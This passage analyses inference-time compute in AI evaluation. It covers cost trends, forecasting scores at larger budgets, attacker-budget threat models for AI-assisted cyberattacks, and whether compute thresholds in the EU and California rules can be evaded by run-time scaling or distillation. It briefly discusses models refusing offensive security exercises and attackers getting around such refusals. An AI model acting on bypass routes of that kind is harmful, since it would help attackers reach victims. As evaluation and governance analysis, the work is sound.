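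Each model's hourly rate is lowest at some level of spending. The rate falls as long as 1% more spending lengthens the horizon by more than 1%, and then it rises. The lowest rates ranged from about $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, and they tended to be higher for models with longer horizons. Ord took this as evidence that some of METR's trend came from spending that can't keep growing. But he had data on only a few models, and he suspected that the chart overstated the costs of OpenAI's models.

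Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that costs also rise simply because the tasks are bigger. Suppose a person costs $120 an hour, and one model does a one-hour task for $6. If a newer model does an eight-hour task for $48, it costs eight times as much, but both models cost 5% of the human price. Progress of this kind could continue without making agents less competitive with people. If the newer model needed $480 for that task, half the human price, part of its gain would have come from spending more for each hour of work. Its cost relative to the person's could then double only once before the two were equal.

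Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but it illustrates the argument with invented data. A comment on the post suggests checking whether costs double faster than horizons. If horizons doubled every four months and costs every three, the cost per hour of horizon would double every year.

With a fixed cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI still found that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. Larger token limits can't explain that growth because the limit never changed. Costs may still have risen, because newer models may have used more of their allowance or cost more per token, but a good deal of the progress came without larger budgets.

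The costs also look better for agents than Ord feared. At $120 an hour, 14 hours of human work costs $1,680. The most expensive of AISI's 50-million-token runs in the March study cost under $60, less than 4% as much. The 14-hour horizon includes later models that may cost more to run, but even at ten times the price, a run would cost little more than a third as much as the human work.

Ord's point about diminishing returns holds up better. At the frontier, a cap of 2.5 million tokens gave a two-hour horizon, or 1.25 million tokens per hour of horizon. Raising the cap to 50 million added 12 hours, at about 4 million tokens each. Returns can fall much further on open-ended work. In the NanoGPT speedrun, METR estimates that no agent kept pace with human spending beyond $3,300. So agents still seem cheap compared with people on cybersecurity tasks with a definite end, but not on a problem where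 people can keep finding improvements.

### Choosing a budget the evaluator can afford

An evaluation needs many runs, so even $10 per run adds up. According to Hugging Face, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, or less than $2 per run. Doing each run eight times to measure reliability would bring the total to about $320,000.

Test budgets are difficult to plan because token use varies so much. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites a finding that two runs with the same prompt can differ 30-fold in tokens. In its own experiments on software faults, replacing a full specification with a plain description of the problem raised token use by 29.7%. A token cap that is high enough for a carefully described fault may therefore be too low when a customer describes the same fault vaguely. Evaluators are short of time as well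 as money. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some told Axios that they now get far less time with models before release.

Testers can save money by running fewer tasks. Hugging Face reports that they can cut some benchmarks of simple questions to a hundredth of their size or less and still rank models in almost the same order. For agents, the best general method achieves only a 2- to 3.5-fold reduction, by keeping the tasks that earlier agents solved 30% to 70% of the time. This is sensible for ranking similar agents, but it removes the very hard tasks on which a new model with a large budget might do something no earlier model could.

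*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recommends successive halving as a starting point for choosing among many agents. In the usual version, the tester runs all of them on a small budget, drops the worse half, gives the rest a larger budget, and repeats this until one remains. But if the small budget limits the tokens in each run, the first round may eliminate an agent that starts slowly but does best in long runs. A safer way to save money in the early rounds is to use fewer tasks while still letting each run go to its full length.

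A tester could look for AISI's "minimum informative budget", beyond which a model solves no more tasks, by raising the budget only for the tasks that remain unsolved. If the model solves none of 30 such tasks with twice the budget, the true share it would solve at that budget is probably below 10%. The tester would still have to rule out an artificial plateau.

A single comparison at two budgets is often weak evidence of how spending affects scores. When *Beyond Success Rate* doubled the spending cap for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20, the score on the security benchmark Cybench rose by only 0.9 points. But the 95% interval ranged from a 4.9-point drop to a 6.9-point gain, so the result is consistent with both a plateau and a gain of over 20 points per tenfold increase in spending.

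### Forecasts from cheaper runs

AISI is also developing ways to forecast high-budget performance from shorter runs. Cerruti argues in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* that safety evaluations need such forecasts because a model that seems safe under a small budget may not be safe under a larger one.

The simplest forecast extends the straight line that scores often follow on a logarithmic axis:

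$$S(B) = S(b) + g\,\log_{10}(B/b),$$

where $g$ is the gain per tenfold increase in budget. Suppose a model scores 20% at 1 million tokens and 26% at 2 million. The slope is 20 points, and the forecast for 50 million tokens is 54%. If the 6-point difference is uncertain by 3 points, the slope is uncertain by 10 and the forecast by about 14, even if the line really is straight. Starting from budgets that are further apart would reduce this error.

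In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain why the line may be straight. On a single task, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve as the budget grows, rising mostly within a fairly narrow range on the logarithmic axis. This rise happens at different budgets for different tasks, so the average across tasks rises smoothly. If a benchmark has about as many tasks that become solvable between 1 and 10 million tokens as between 10 and 100 million, its average curve will be nearly straight.

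They conclude that forecasters should model individual tasks. Their full evaluation takes five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. Those 535 runs would cost about $5,350 per model at AISI's average of $10 per run. Statistical fits to just 20 runs, cut off at 1 million tokens, were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. But telling which model is better is easier than predicting how it will score at 50 million tokens, and Jorgensen and colleagues found that it is hard to predict which tasks a new model will start to solve.

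An even cheaper approach avoids agent runs entirely. Song, Sutawika and colleagues, in *PACE: A Proxy for Agentic Capability Evaluation*, predict agent scores from ordinary test questions. (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's method for judging multi-agent systems has the same name but is unrelated.) They started with nearly 60,000 questions from 19 benchmarks and the scores of 14 models. For each of four agent benchmarks, they looked for questions on which the models' scores rose and fell with their agent scores, or which captured broad differences between the models. A weighted sum of a model's answers to the selected questions then gives the forecast:

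$$\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Cx_C,$$

where each $x$ is the model's score on one question and each $w$ is a weight learned from the other models.

Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks costs about $595, while most of the candidate questions cost around a cent each. Song and colleagues tested the method by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score from the rest. The average error was under 4 points, and the method picked the better of two models about 85% of the time.

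PACE can save money when a developer wants a quick estimate for a model similar to those already tested. But 14 models are very few for choosing among 60,000 questions, and the forecast applies only to the scaffold and budget used to get the original agent scores. PACE will miss the improvement if a new model handles long runs much better than its predecessor but answers short questions no better. AISI found this kind of progress at larger budgets.

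### When an extrapolation fails

The straight line can end because the benchmark runs out of tasks. The tasks in AISI's short cybersecurity suite take at most 12 hours, so once a model solves them, more tokens can't raise its score. The model might still benefit from a larger budget on a longer task, but the curve from this suite wouldn't show it.

A forecast can also miss successes that appear only at large token budgets. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who extended a line through the completion rates at 1 and 10 million tokens would have predicted a rate of zero at every larger budget. The tester could extrapolate from the number of completed steps instead, but the last steps may be much harder than the first.

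Agents may stop making good use of their tokens, as they did in the long runs by Liu and colleagues. A forecast based on the steepest part of those curves would have been too high. More compute can also coincide with a lower score. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tested agents that generate several plans and several possible actions for each plan. On one web benchmark, the success rate was 83.3% with one plan and one action, and 80.6% with two plans and four actions each. The drop may be chance, but generating eight times as many candidate actions brought no visible benefit.

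Most of the evidence for steady gains comes from tasks that a program can check, such as code and cybersecurity exercises. In METR's November update, models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. A slope measured on software tasks is little reason to expect that more tokens would have made them useful.

Before relying on a forecast, a tester can test the forecasting method on an older model with complete data by hiding the results after 1 million tokens and predicting the score at 50 million. This won't show which additional tasks the next model will solve, so part of the budget should still go to full-length runs of the next model on the hardest tasks.

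## Compute as a measure of what an attacker could do

An attacker's budget seems to offer a simple way to turn a performance–cost curve into an estimate of risk. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of simulated break-ins on a budget of $10 per attempt, 40% on $100 and 60% on $1,000. A tester who estimates that a criminal gang could spend $1,000 on attacking a company would then report a 60% risk of a break-in.

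Even if the estimate of the gang's budget is right, the curve holds only for the tester's model, technique and simulated network. It also measures success on test tasks, not the harm an attack would cause.

### The case for testing on an attacker's budget

An attacker's budget is easier to estimate than their talent or intent, and we can compare it with the cost of a test to see whether the test was too small. AI developers can sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its glossary describes a typical non-state attacker as having roughly the capability of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The most expensive run in AISI's March study cost under $60. If an agent fails at that price, we learn little about what such a group could do with it.

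The code uses this description to set how well companies must protect their models from theft, but it gives no such figure for elicitation. Signatories do agree to match the elicitation capabilities of the misusers relevant to each risk scenario, and to give evaluators enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' practices with the code, lists flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests as an example of adapting run-time compute. A flexible limit helps, but it may still be far below what an attacker would spend.

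According to its changelog, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) originally specified using 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, because specific methods can become outdated. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July 2026 version no longer has that requirement, although the company still promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk.

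*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers. One criterion was whether a policy justifies its elicitation methods as comprehensive. OpenAI scored 90% on this criterion, Anthropic (under its earlier policy) and Microsoft scored 75%, and five companies scored zero. Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledged that tests need to match realistic attackers but gave no quantities. The scores involve judgment and cover only what companies wrote down, so a company may test more thoroughly than its policy suggests.

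### One budget, many targets

The gang could split its $1,000 across 100 similar companies. At $10 each, the example curve predicts 20 break-ins, compared with 0.6 if the gang spends everything on one company. A gang that wants ransom money will probably prefer the 20, but a spy who needs one particular company's files has to pay for the longer run. Before choosing a point on the curve, the tester therefore has to know how many targets the attacker would accept.

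Profits from one attack can also fund the next. At $10 per attempt and a 20% success rate, a successful break-in costs an average of $50 in compute. If it earns more than the attacker's total costs, the starting budget limits only how quickly the attacker can expand. Wei and colleagues note that ransomware victims pay over a billion dollars a year by some estimates, so heavy spending on compute could make financial sense.

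Budgets also differ greatly between attackers. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organization RAND define five levels of attacker. The highest is comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. Neither this description nor the EU's can be converted into a compute budget, because much of the money would go to wages. Ten professionals working for four months at $75 an hour would cost about $480,000.

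### Technique, skill and access

Technique matters even when the compute budget is fixed. In Wei's experiment, the best way of using 8 GPU-hours raised an agent's success rate by more than 40% over the baseline. The tester could assume that the attacker uses the best technique on the cost frontier, but this would overestimate a beginner who can't set up that technique and underestimate an expert with a better one. Skill can also replace compute, because an expert who notices that an agent is pursuing a dead end can stop it after two minutes instead of letting it use another million tokens.

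An attacker needs access to a model as well as compute. *Beyond Success Rate* gave several models the same cap of $2.10 per run on Cybench, a set of offensive security exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% because it refused 106 of 117 runs. After the testers' account passed an OpenAI verification check, the same model scored 87.2%. The two sets of runs were about two weeks apart and other conditions may have changed, so verification may not account for the whole difference. Claude Fable 5 scored zero because it refused all 117 runs, so its score doesn't measure its skill at these exercises.

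An attacker who can't get a verified account might use an openly released model instead. DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 86.4% with no refusals, close to the 94.1% of the best model, GPT-5.5. Lacking access to the best closed models would therefore do little to hinder an attacker on these exercises.

Under the EU code, developers should give evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. This is a sensible way to find out what someone who stole the model could do. A customer who has to get around refusals would do worse on the same compute budget, at least until somebody publishes a reliable way to bypass them.

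### When an attacker can't simply retry

Security tests are unusually favorable to repeated attempts because the agent can restart from a clean copy, learns immediately when it has succeeded, and usually faces no defenders.

A simple model shows how much detection can matter. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and after each failure there is a probability $d$ that the defenders lock the attacker out for good. To make another attempt, the attacker has to fail without being locked out, which has probability

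$$r = (1-p)(1-d).$$

The chance of getting in within $k$ attempts is then

$$p + pr + pr^2 + \dots + pr^{k-1} = \frac{p\,(1-r^k)}{1-r}.$$

With $p = 5\%$, the results are:

| Chance of a lockout after each failure | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 5% | 19% | 21% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

A test without detection measures only the first row. With a 20% chance of a lockout, going from 10 to 100 attempts barely raises the attacker's chance of success, however little compute each one takes. This limit applies to a single target, so a gang that doesn't care whom it attacks can move on to another company.

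Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker can also study a target, build a copy that behaves like it, and improve the agent on the copy before attacking the real system. If the target company uses widely available software, the attacker can install the same version and fail many times without anyone noticing. The number of practice attempts then depends mainly on compute, while the real attack may need only one attempt. Practice helps less if the copy leaves out something important, such as the company's monitoring or its employees' habits.

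Checking the result can cost far more than producing it. If an attempt costs $c$, checking it costs $v$ and a proportion $p$ of attempts succeed, the expected cost of a confirmed success is

$$\frac{c+v}{p}.$$

At $1 per attempt and a 5% success rate, a success costs an average of $20 if checking each attempt is free. If each check takes $100 of laboratory work, a success costs $2,020, and making the model ten times cheaper would save less than 1%. This is one reason curves from cybersecurity exercises are a poor guide to biological risks. An agent might write a hundred possible protocols for a few dollars, but somebody would have to test them in a laboratory to find out which ones work.

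### From a solved task to harm

After breaking in, the gang may still have to find valuable files, copy them out and get the victim to pay. If the break-in and each of these three steps have a 60% chance of success, and the chances are independent, the whole crime succeeds only 13% of the time. In practice the chances are probably not independent, since a gang that is good at one step may be good at the others. A tester can avoid some of this guesswork by testing the whole sequence, as AISI does in its simulated networks.

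The tester should also ask what the attacker could do without the agent. If the gang already had a 50% chance of breaking in with ordinary tools, an agent that raises it to 60% adds 10 percentage points of risk. Anthropic includes such a comparison in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which considers whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, for instance if only the best AI models of 2023 existed. The policy describes the team's skill as well as its money. The team has millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programs.

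A success rate also leaves out the size of the harm, because every solved task counts equally. Twenty break-ins at small shops may do less damage than one at a hospital, so two agents with the same 60% score could pose very different risks.

### How a budget limit ages

A limit such as "no serious capability for less than $1,000" becomes outdated as prices fall. If the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of $f$ each year, the time until a $1,000 capability costs $100 is

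$$t = \frac{1}{\log_{10} f} \text{ years}.$$

Published estimates of $f$ vary widely. In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price per token of models that reach a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and score, with a median of 50. Later that year, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated a factor of 5 to 10 in *The Price of Progress*. They looked at the cost of running whole benchmarks, which depends on how many tokens a model uses to reach the score as well as on the price per token.

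| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Time from $1,000 to $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, low | 5 times | 17 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, high | 10 times | 12 months |
| Epoch AI, slowest | 9 times | 13 months |
| Epoch AI, median | 50 times | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, fastest | 900 times | 4 months |

The slower estimates are probably the better guide for agents, because an attacker pays for the whole run, not a fixed number of tokens. But neither source measured the price of a cyberattack, and the trends from 2025 may not have continued.

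In the example, a tenfold fall in price would raise the success rate at $100 from 40% to 60%. A tester who assumed a $100 attacker would have to raise the estimated success rate by 20 percentage points after 4 to 17 months. Much of the fall in price comes from newer models that do the same work more cheaply, but someone with a stolen copy of one model would benefit only from cheaper hardware and better software for running it.

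Few developers' policies take this into account. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies on whether they monitor outside changes that affect risk, such as better-equipped attackers or cheaper elicitation. Ten scored 10% or less. Meta scored 25%, partly because it acknowledges that financial constraints may become less of a barrier to misuse.

### Offense and defense on the same cost axis

Defenders can buy compute too, so an attacker's budget has to be considered alongside theirs. *Beyond Success Rate*, from July 2026, compares offensive and defensive security tasks in dollars. It uses the same basic agent for both and changes only the tools.

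The offensive tasks are Cybench's 39 capture-the-flag challenges. The defensive tasks come from BOTS v1, a public competition about two attacks on a fictional company. The agent searches the company's security logs to answer 31 questions worth 10,300 points in total. After a wrong answer, the agent gets a hint, which reduces the points still available. Each model attempted every task three times.

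On the defensive tasks, the cost includes paid lookups as well as model tokens. A web search costs half a cent, and buying the ownership history of a web address costs $1.29, more than half the usual $2.10 cap. The cost excludes the log-search system and human analysts' time.

To see what the last part of the budget added, the researchers rescored the finished runs with a cap of $0.80:

| Model | Offense: $0.80 → $2.10 | Gain (points) | Defense: $0.80 → $2.10 | Gain (points) |
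|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 18.8 | 91.3% → 93.9% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 10.3 | 73.0% → 73.0% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 2.6 | 74.1% → 81.0% | 6.9 |

A fourth model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, had a cap of $0.75 on the offensive tasks, so its runs can't show what happens above $0.80.

"Compute-Aware Evaluation of AI Agents" concludes that more compute improves offense, while defense depends more on choosing the right searches. On Cybench, a longer run gives the agent more chances to recover from a false start. On BOTS v1, a longer run often adds searches after the agent has already missed the important log field. DeepSeek v4 Flash used 4,450 tool calls on the defensive tasks and scored 73.0%, while Opus 4.8 used 603 and scored 93.9%.

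The contrast between offense and defense holds for DeepSeek v4 Flash, but the results for the other two models give it little support. GPT-5.5 gained more on defense than on offense. Opus 4.8 had less than 9 points left to gain on defense, so its gain there could not have matched its gain on offense. The extra money removed 42% of Opus 4.8's remaining failures on offense and 30% on defense. For GPT-5.5, the figures are 31% and 27%.

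The one direct test of a larger defensive budget is also weak. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 added 0.9 points on BOTS v1. (An earlier statement wrongly attributed this result to Cybench.) But the agent spent less in total under the higher cap ($39.29) than under the lower one ($43.50). A limit of 250 messages also cut off 14 of the 93 attempts under the higher cap and 8 under the lower one, which could have made performance appear to plateau.

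Some models may have memorized the defensive answers, since the competition dates from 2017. Given only the text of the questions and no tools, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points, Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%, and Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6%. Producing a memorized answer takes almost no compute, so memorization raises scores at the start of the curve and leaves fewer points to gain from a larger budget.

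The published cost per solved challenge overstates the cost of a successful run, because it divides the cost of all three attempts at every challenge by the average number solved in one round. For GPT-5.5 on Cybench, the published figure is $1.16, but the cost per successful run is a third of that, about $0.39. The same correction gives $0.48 for DeepSeek v4 Flash and $1.06 for Opus 4.8.

Even a clear difference between the curves wouldn't show that attackers gain more from AI than defenders do. BOTS v1 tests how well an agent investigates an attack that has already happened, but defenders also look for faults in their own software before an attacker finds them. That work resembles Cybench much more closely, and defenders can restart it as often as they like. The study also stops at a few dollars per task, so it doesn't measure what either side would gain from spending thousands.

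### Stating the assumptions in a threat model

A threat model is a description of who might attack, what they want and what they have to work with. "An attacker with $5,000" is too vague to test. A more useful version would specify:

| Assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| Budget | $5,000 for model calls at October 2026 prices, not counting labor |
| Targets | Any of 200 small companies that use the same software |
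| Technique | Fresh attempts with a public scaffold, after practice on a copy |
| Skill | One person with two years of experience in security testing |
| Access | An openly released model that the attacker can fine-tune |
| Environment | About three attempts per company before a lockout, with success obvious at once |
| Harm | Copying customer records, compared with what the same person could do without an agent |

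These details change which part of the curve matters. The budget allows $25 per company, or about $8 for each of three attempts, if we ignore the cost of practice. The tester should therefore measure the chance of success within three attempts at $8 each. The score from a single $5,000 run would apply to a different attacker, one who is targeting a particular company and can stay unnoticed for much longer.

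Some of the assumptions will be guesses, so the tester should vary the least certain ones and report how the result changes. For example, the score might fall by half if the defenders would notice after one attempt instead of three. If doubling the attacker's budget barely changes the score, estimating that budget more precisely isn't worth much effort. The tester should also give the threat model an expiry date, because prices are falling. At the rates in the price table, in about 4 to 17 months the same attacker could afford runs that cost $80 today.

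## Training-compute thresholds when capability can be added after training

Some laws also use compute as a stand-in for risk, but they count the compute used to train a model, not the compute an attacker or customer might later use to run it. If run-time compute can raise a model's abilities far enough, a model that deserves scrutiny may fall below the legal threshold.

### What crossing a threshold triggers

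The EU's AI Act has extra rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes such capabilities if training the model took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations.

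In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) gives an approximation for large language models:

$$C \approx 6PD,$$

where $C$ is training compute, $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, just over the threshold. Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so the true figure for this model could be on either side of it.

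The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen before training starts. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks for as long as the model exists, protect the model against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

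A developer can contest the classification by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. That standard rises over time, so a model just over the threshold has a better case today than it would have had in 2023. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, and the developer can't avoid them by citing its safeguards.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a higher threshold. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, differs from the EU Act in several ways:

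| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than $10^{25}$ operations | More than $10^{26}$ operations |
| Effect of crossing it | A presumption that the developer can contest | The model is a "frontier model" by definition |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, protect the model, report serious incidents | Publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents |
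| Extra duties for large companies | None based on revenue | Above $500 million in revenue: publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Capable models below the threshold | The Commission can designate them | Not covered |

Other states have copied California's threshold. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the new Illinois law also uses $10^{26}$ operations and takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's amended RAISE Act.

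### Which computation counts

The EU compute total includes fine-tuning and the generation of private training data. If a developer generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The total leaves out evaluations, failed experiments whose results the developer discards, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns from. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Its definition doesn't mention data generation.

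Neither threshold includes the compute that customers use to run the finished model, so an agent that gets 50 million tokens per task has the same legal status as one that gets 50,000.

### More compute for a finished model

The philosopher Toby Ord made this gap central to a wider argument about governance. In February 2025, his *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* warned that greater use of run-time compute could derail governance by training-compute thresholds. In October, his *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* made the softer claim that greater use of run-time compute could undermine those thresholds.

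His main example is a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. If it used 10,000 times more run-time compute, it might perform like a model trained with $10^{27}$ operations, ten times the California threshold.

Few users could afford that much compute on every task, but some don't need to. Suppose the smaller model has 50 billion active parameters and normally uses 10,000 tokens per task. At two operations per parameter per token, a task takes $10^{15}$ operations, or $10^{19}$ with the extra compute. A thousand such tasks would take $10^{22}$ operations, one hundred-thousandth of the larger model's training compute, and it would take about 100 million tasks to match that compute. Ord therefore expects the threat to come first from someone who spends heavily on a few important tasks.

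The example depends on performance continuing to rise as compute increases 10,000-fold. Ord acknowledges that current techniques often reach a plateau that no amount of extra compute can overcome, and that getting past it takes substantial research. But he notes that companies are doing this research. For instance, OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

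### The exchange rate between training and run-time compute

Ord and his critics both use an estimate that Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson published through Epoch AI in 2023, before reasoning models existed. According to Ord, the estimate is that ten times more run-time compute improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute, and that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

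If that rate held throughout, raising run-time compute by a factor of $k$ would be worth multiplying training compute by

$$k^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 1.$$

With $k = 10{,}000$, this is between about 100 and 10,000. Ord's factor of 1,000 is in the middle of the range, but his four orders of magnitude may extend past the point where the gains level off.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested Ord's argument against public benchmark results. He wrote the analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team has proposed an international agreement to halt superintelligence development. The agreement would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and monitor those above $10^{22}$. A loophole in it would matter even more than one in the EU or California rules,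 which use thresholds to select models for scrutiny rather than to prohibit them.

Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and by the number of output tokens they used on each of four benchmarks, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. He found that scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any given token count. Diminishing returns appeared in every half-year period, although newer models' scores generally peaked at higher token counts.

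He also estimated how much extra run-time compute makes up for less training compute. To score 70% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, models trained with about $10^{24}$ operations needed 1.6 million tokens for the benchmark, while models with ten times the training compute needed 111,300. He concludes that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more run-time compute.

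### Problems with the 1.4 figure

The two token counts, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. They don't support the figure of 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25.

Comparing models by tokens is also different from comparing them by compute, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and uses fewer operations per token. We can estimate this difference in two ways. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b differ ninefold in training compute, but the larger one has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. By contrast, under the Chinchilla rule for making the best use of a training budget, a model trained with ten times as much compute would be about 3.2 times larger.

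| Basis | Extra run-time use needed to save a factor of 10 in training | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Stated result | 25 times the tokens | 1.4 |
| Reported token counts | 14.4 times the tokens | 1.16 |
| Converted to compute, size ratio of 1.4 | about 10 times the compute | 1.0 |
| Converted to compute, size ratio of 3.2 | about 4.5 times the compute | 0.66 |

Each correction makes run-time compute a cheaper substitute for training, which helps Ord's argument and weakens the case that thresholds are safe.

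These rates are all imprecise. Each group covers a wide range of training compute, so two models from groups a factor of ten apart could differ in training compute by a factor of anywhere from about 3 to 32. For most closed models, the training figures are also third-party estimates.

The points at different token counts on the curves also come from different models, rather than from one agent run at several budgets, and these models may differ in age, training method and developer. If the models that used the most tokens were inefficient, the curve would flatten even though a better model could have used the same budget well. Newer models also tend to be trained with more compute and better methods, so some of the advantage that Ruiloba Portilla attributes to compute may come from the methods.

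His comparison of the two gpt-oss models avoids much of this, because the same company released both on the same day. The larger model scored higher at every budget tested. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, it also gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. Each gain was measured between only two reasoning settings, so these results can't show whether the gains level off.

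Ruiloba Portilla suggests that run-time compute replaces training compute most effectively on harder, longer tasks. The gpt-oss results are evidence for the opposite, because if the larger model gains more from each token on hard tasks, giving both models more tokens widens the gap between them.

Diminishing returns per token don't establish an upper limit either, since a score that keeps rising in a straight line on a logarithmic axis also has diminishing returns. Ruiloba Portilla's evidence for a limit is that his pooled curves, which come from sets of questions, flatten. But in AISI's tests, agents on short cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Ruiloba Portilla's analysis also leaves out repeated attempts, which suit an attacker who can easily tell when an attempt has worked.

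The gpt-oss models provide decent evidence that training compute still matters at a fixed run-time budget. This counters the claim that training-compute thresholds have become meaningless, but it doesn't show that every model below a threshold is safe.

### Training on the outputs of expensive runs

Ord's second route would make the extra ability permanent. A developer gives a model a lot of extra compute at run time, trains a new model to produce equally good answers without it, and then repeats the process with the new model. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification.

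In each round of training, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games of Go against itself with the help of a search through possible moves, and its network then learned to predict what the search would choose. After 40 days, the system had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Without search, the final network still had a rating of 3,055, a professional level.

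Unlike Go, most real work has no exact rules for judging success. Ord accepts that the method may stall quickly with language models, and in October 2025 he knew of no company that had made it work. Ruiloba Portilla calls the more recent evidence circumstantial. The method is becoming more affordable because running models is getting much cheaper, but he can't tell from his data whether anyone is using it.

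Unlike customers' spending, much of this compute counts toward the EU threshold, because the developer uses it to generate private training data. The main exception is the compute used to train the parent model. Suppose a parent with 200 billion active parameters took $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, and generating a trillion tokens of worked solutions with it takes another $4 \times 10^{23}$. If a smaller model is then trained on those solutions in a run of $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, its official total is $5.4 \times 10^{24}$, about half the threshold. Including the parent's training would bring the total to about $8.5 \times 10^{25}$.

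If the same company makes both models, the European Commission might treat the smaller one as a version of the parent, since its guidelines define a model's lifecycle broadly. A separate company that trains a model on the parent's answers can argue more strongly that its model is new. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also raises, but does not answer, the question of whether a small model's total training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its data.

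Ord also worries that a company could secretly improve a model through many rounds, because on his reading the EU threshold requires oversight only when a developer puts the model on the EU market. California goes further by requiring large developers to send the state a summary, every three months by default, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

### A first filter or a measure of risk

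Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these thresholds in a 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models regularly outperform older, much larger ones, and techniques applied after training add abilities that training compute barely reflects. She also argues that no one can reliably predict the scale at which a dangerous ability will appear, so a fixed threshold gives false precision. Hooker prefers thresholds that are updated as the field changes and combined with other indicators of risk.

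Later evidence supports her on the first two points. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though new reasoning techniques helped it do better on many useful tasks. Epoch AI also estimates that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. If training GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, a common estimate, those models would be above the EU threshold but below California's.

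In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter that picks out models for notification and testing. They don't claim that compute measures risk, and they think a model's safeguards should be based on the test results. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test, and outsiders can check the estimate. Because large training runs are expensive, the filter also spares small companies. Heim and Koessler argue that no other available measure has all these advantages.

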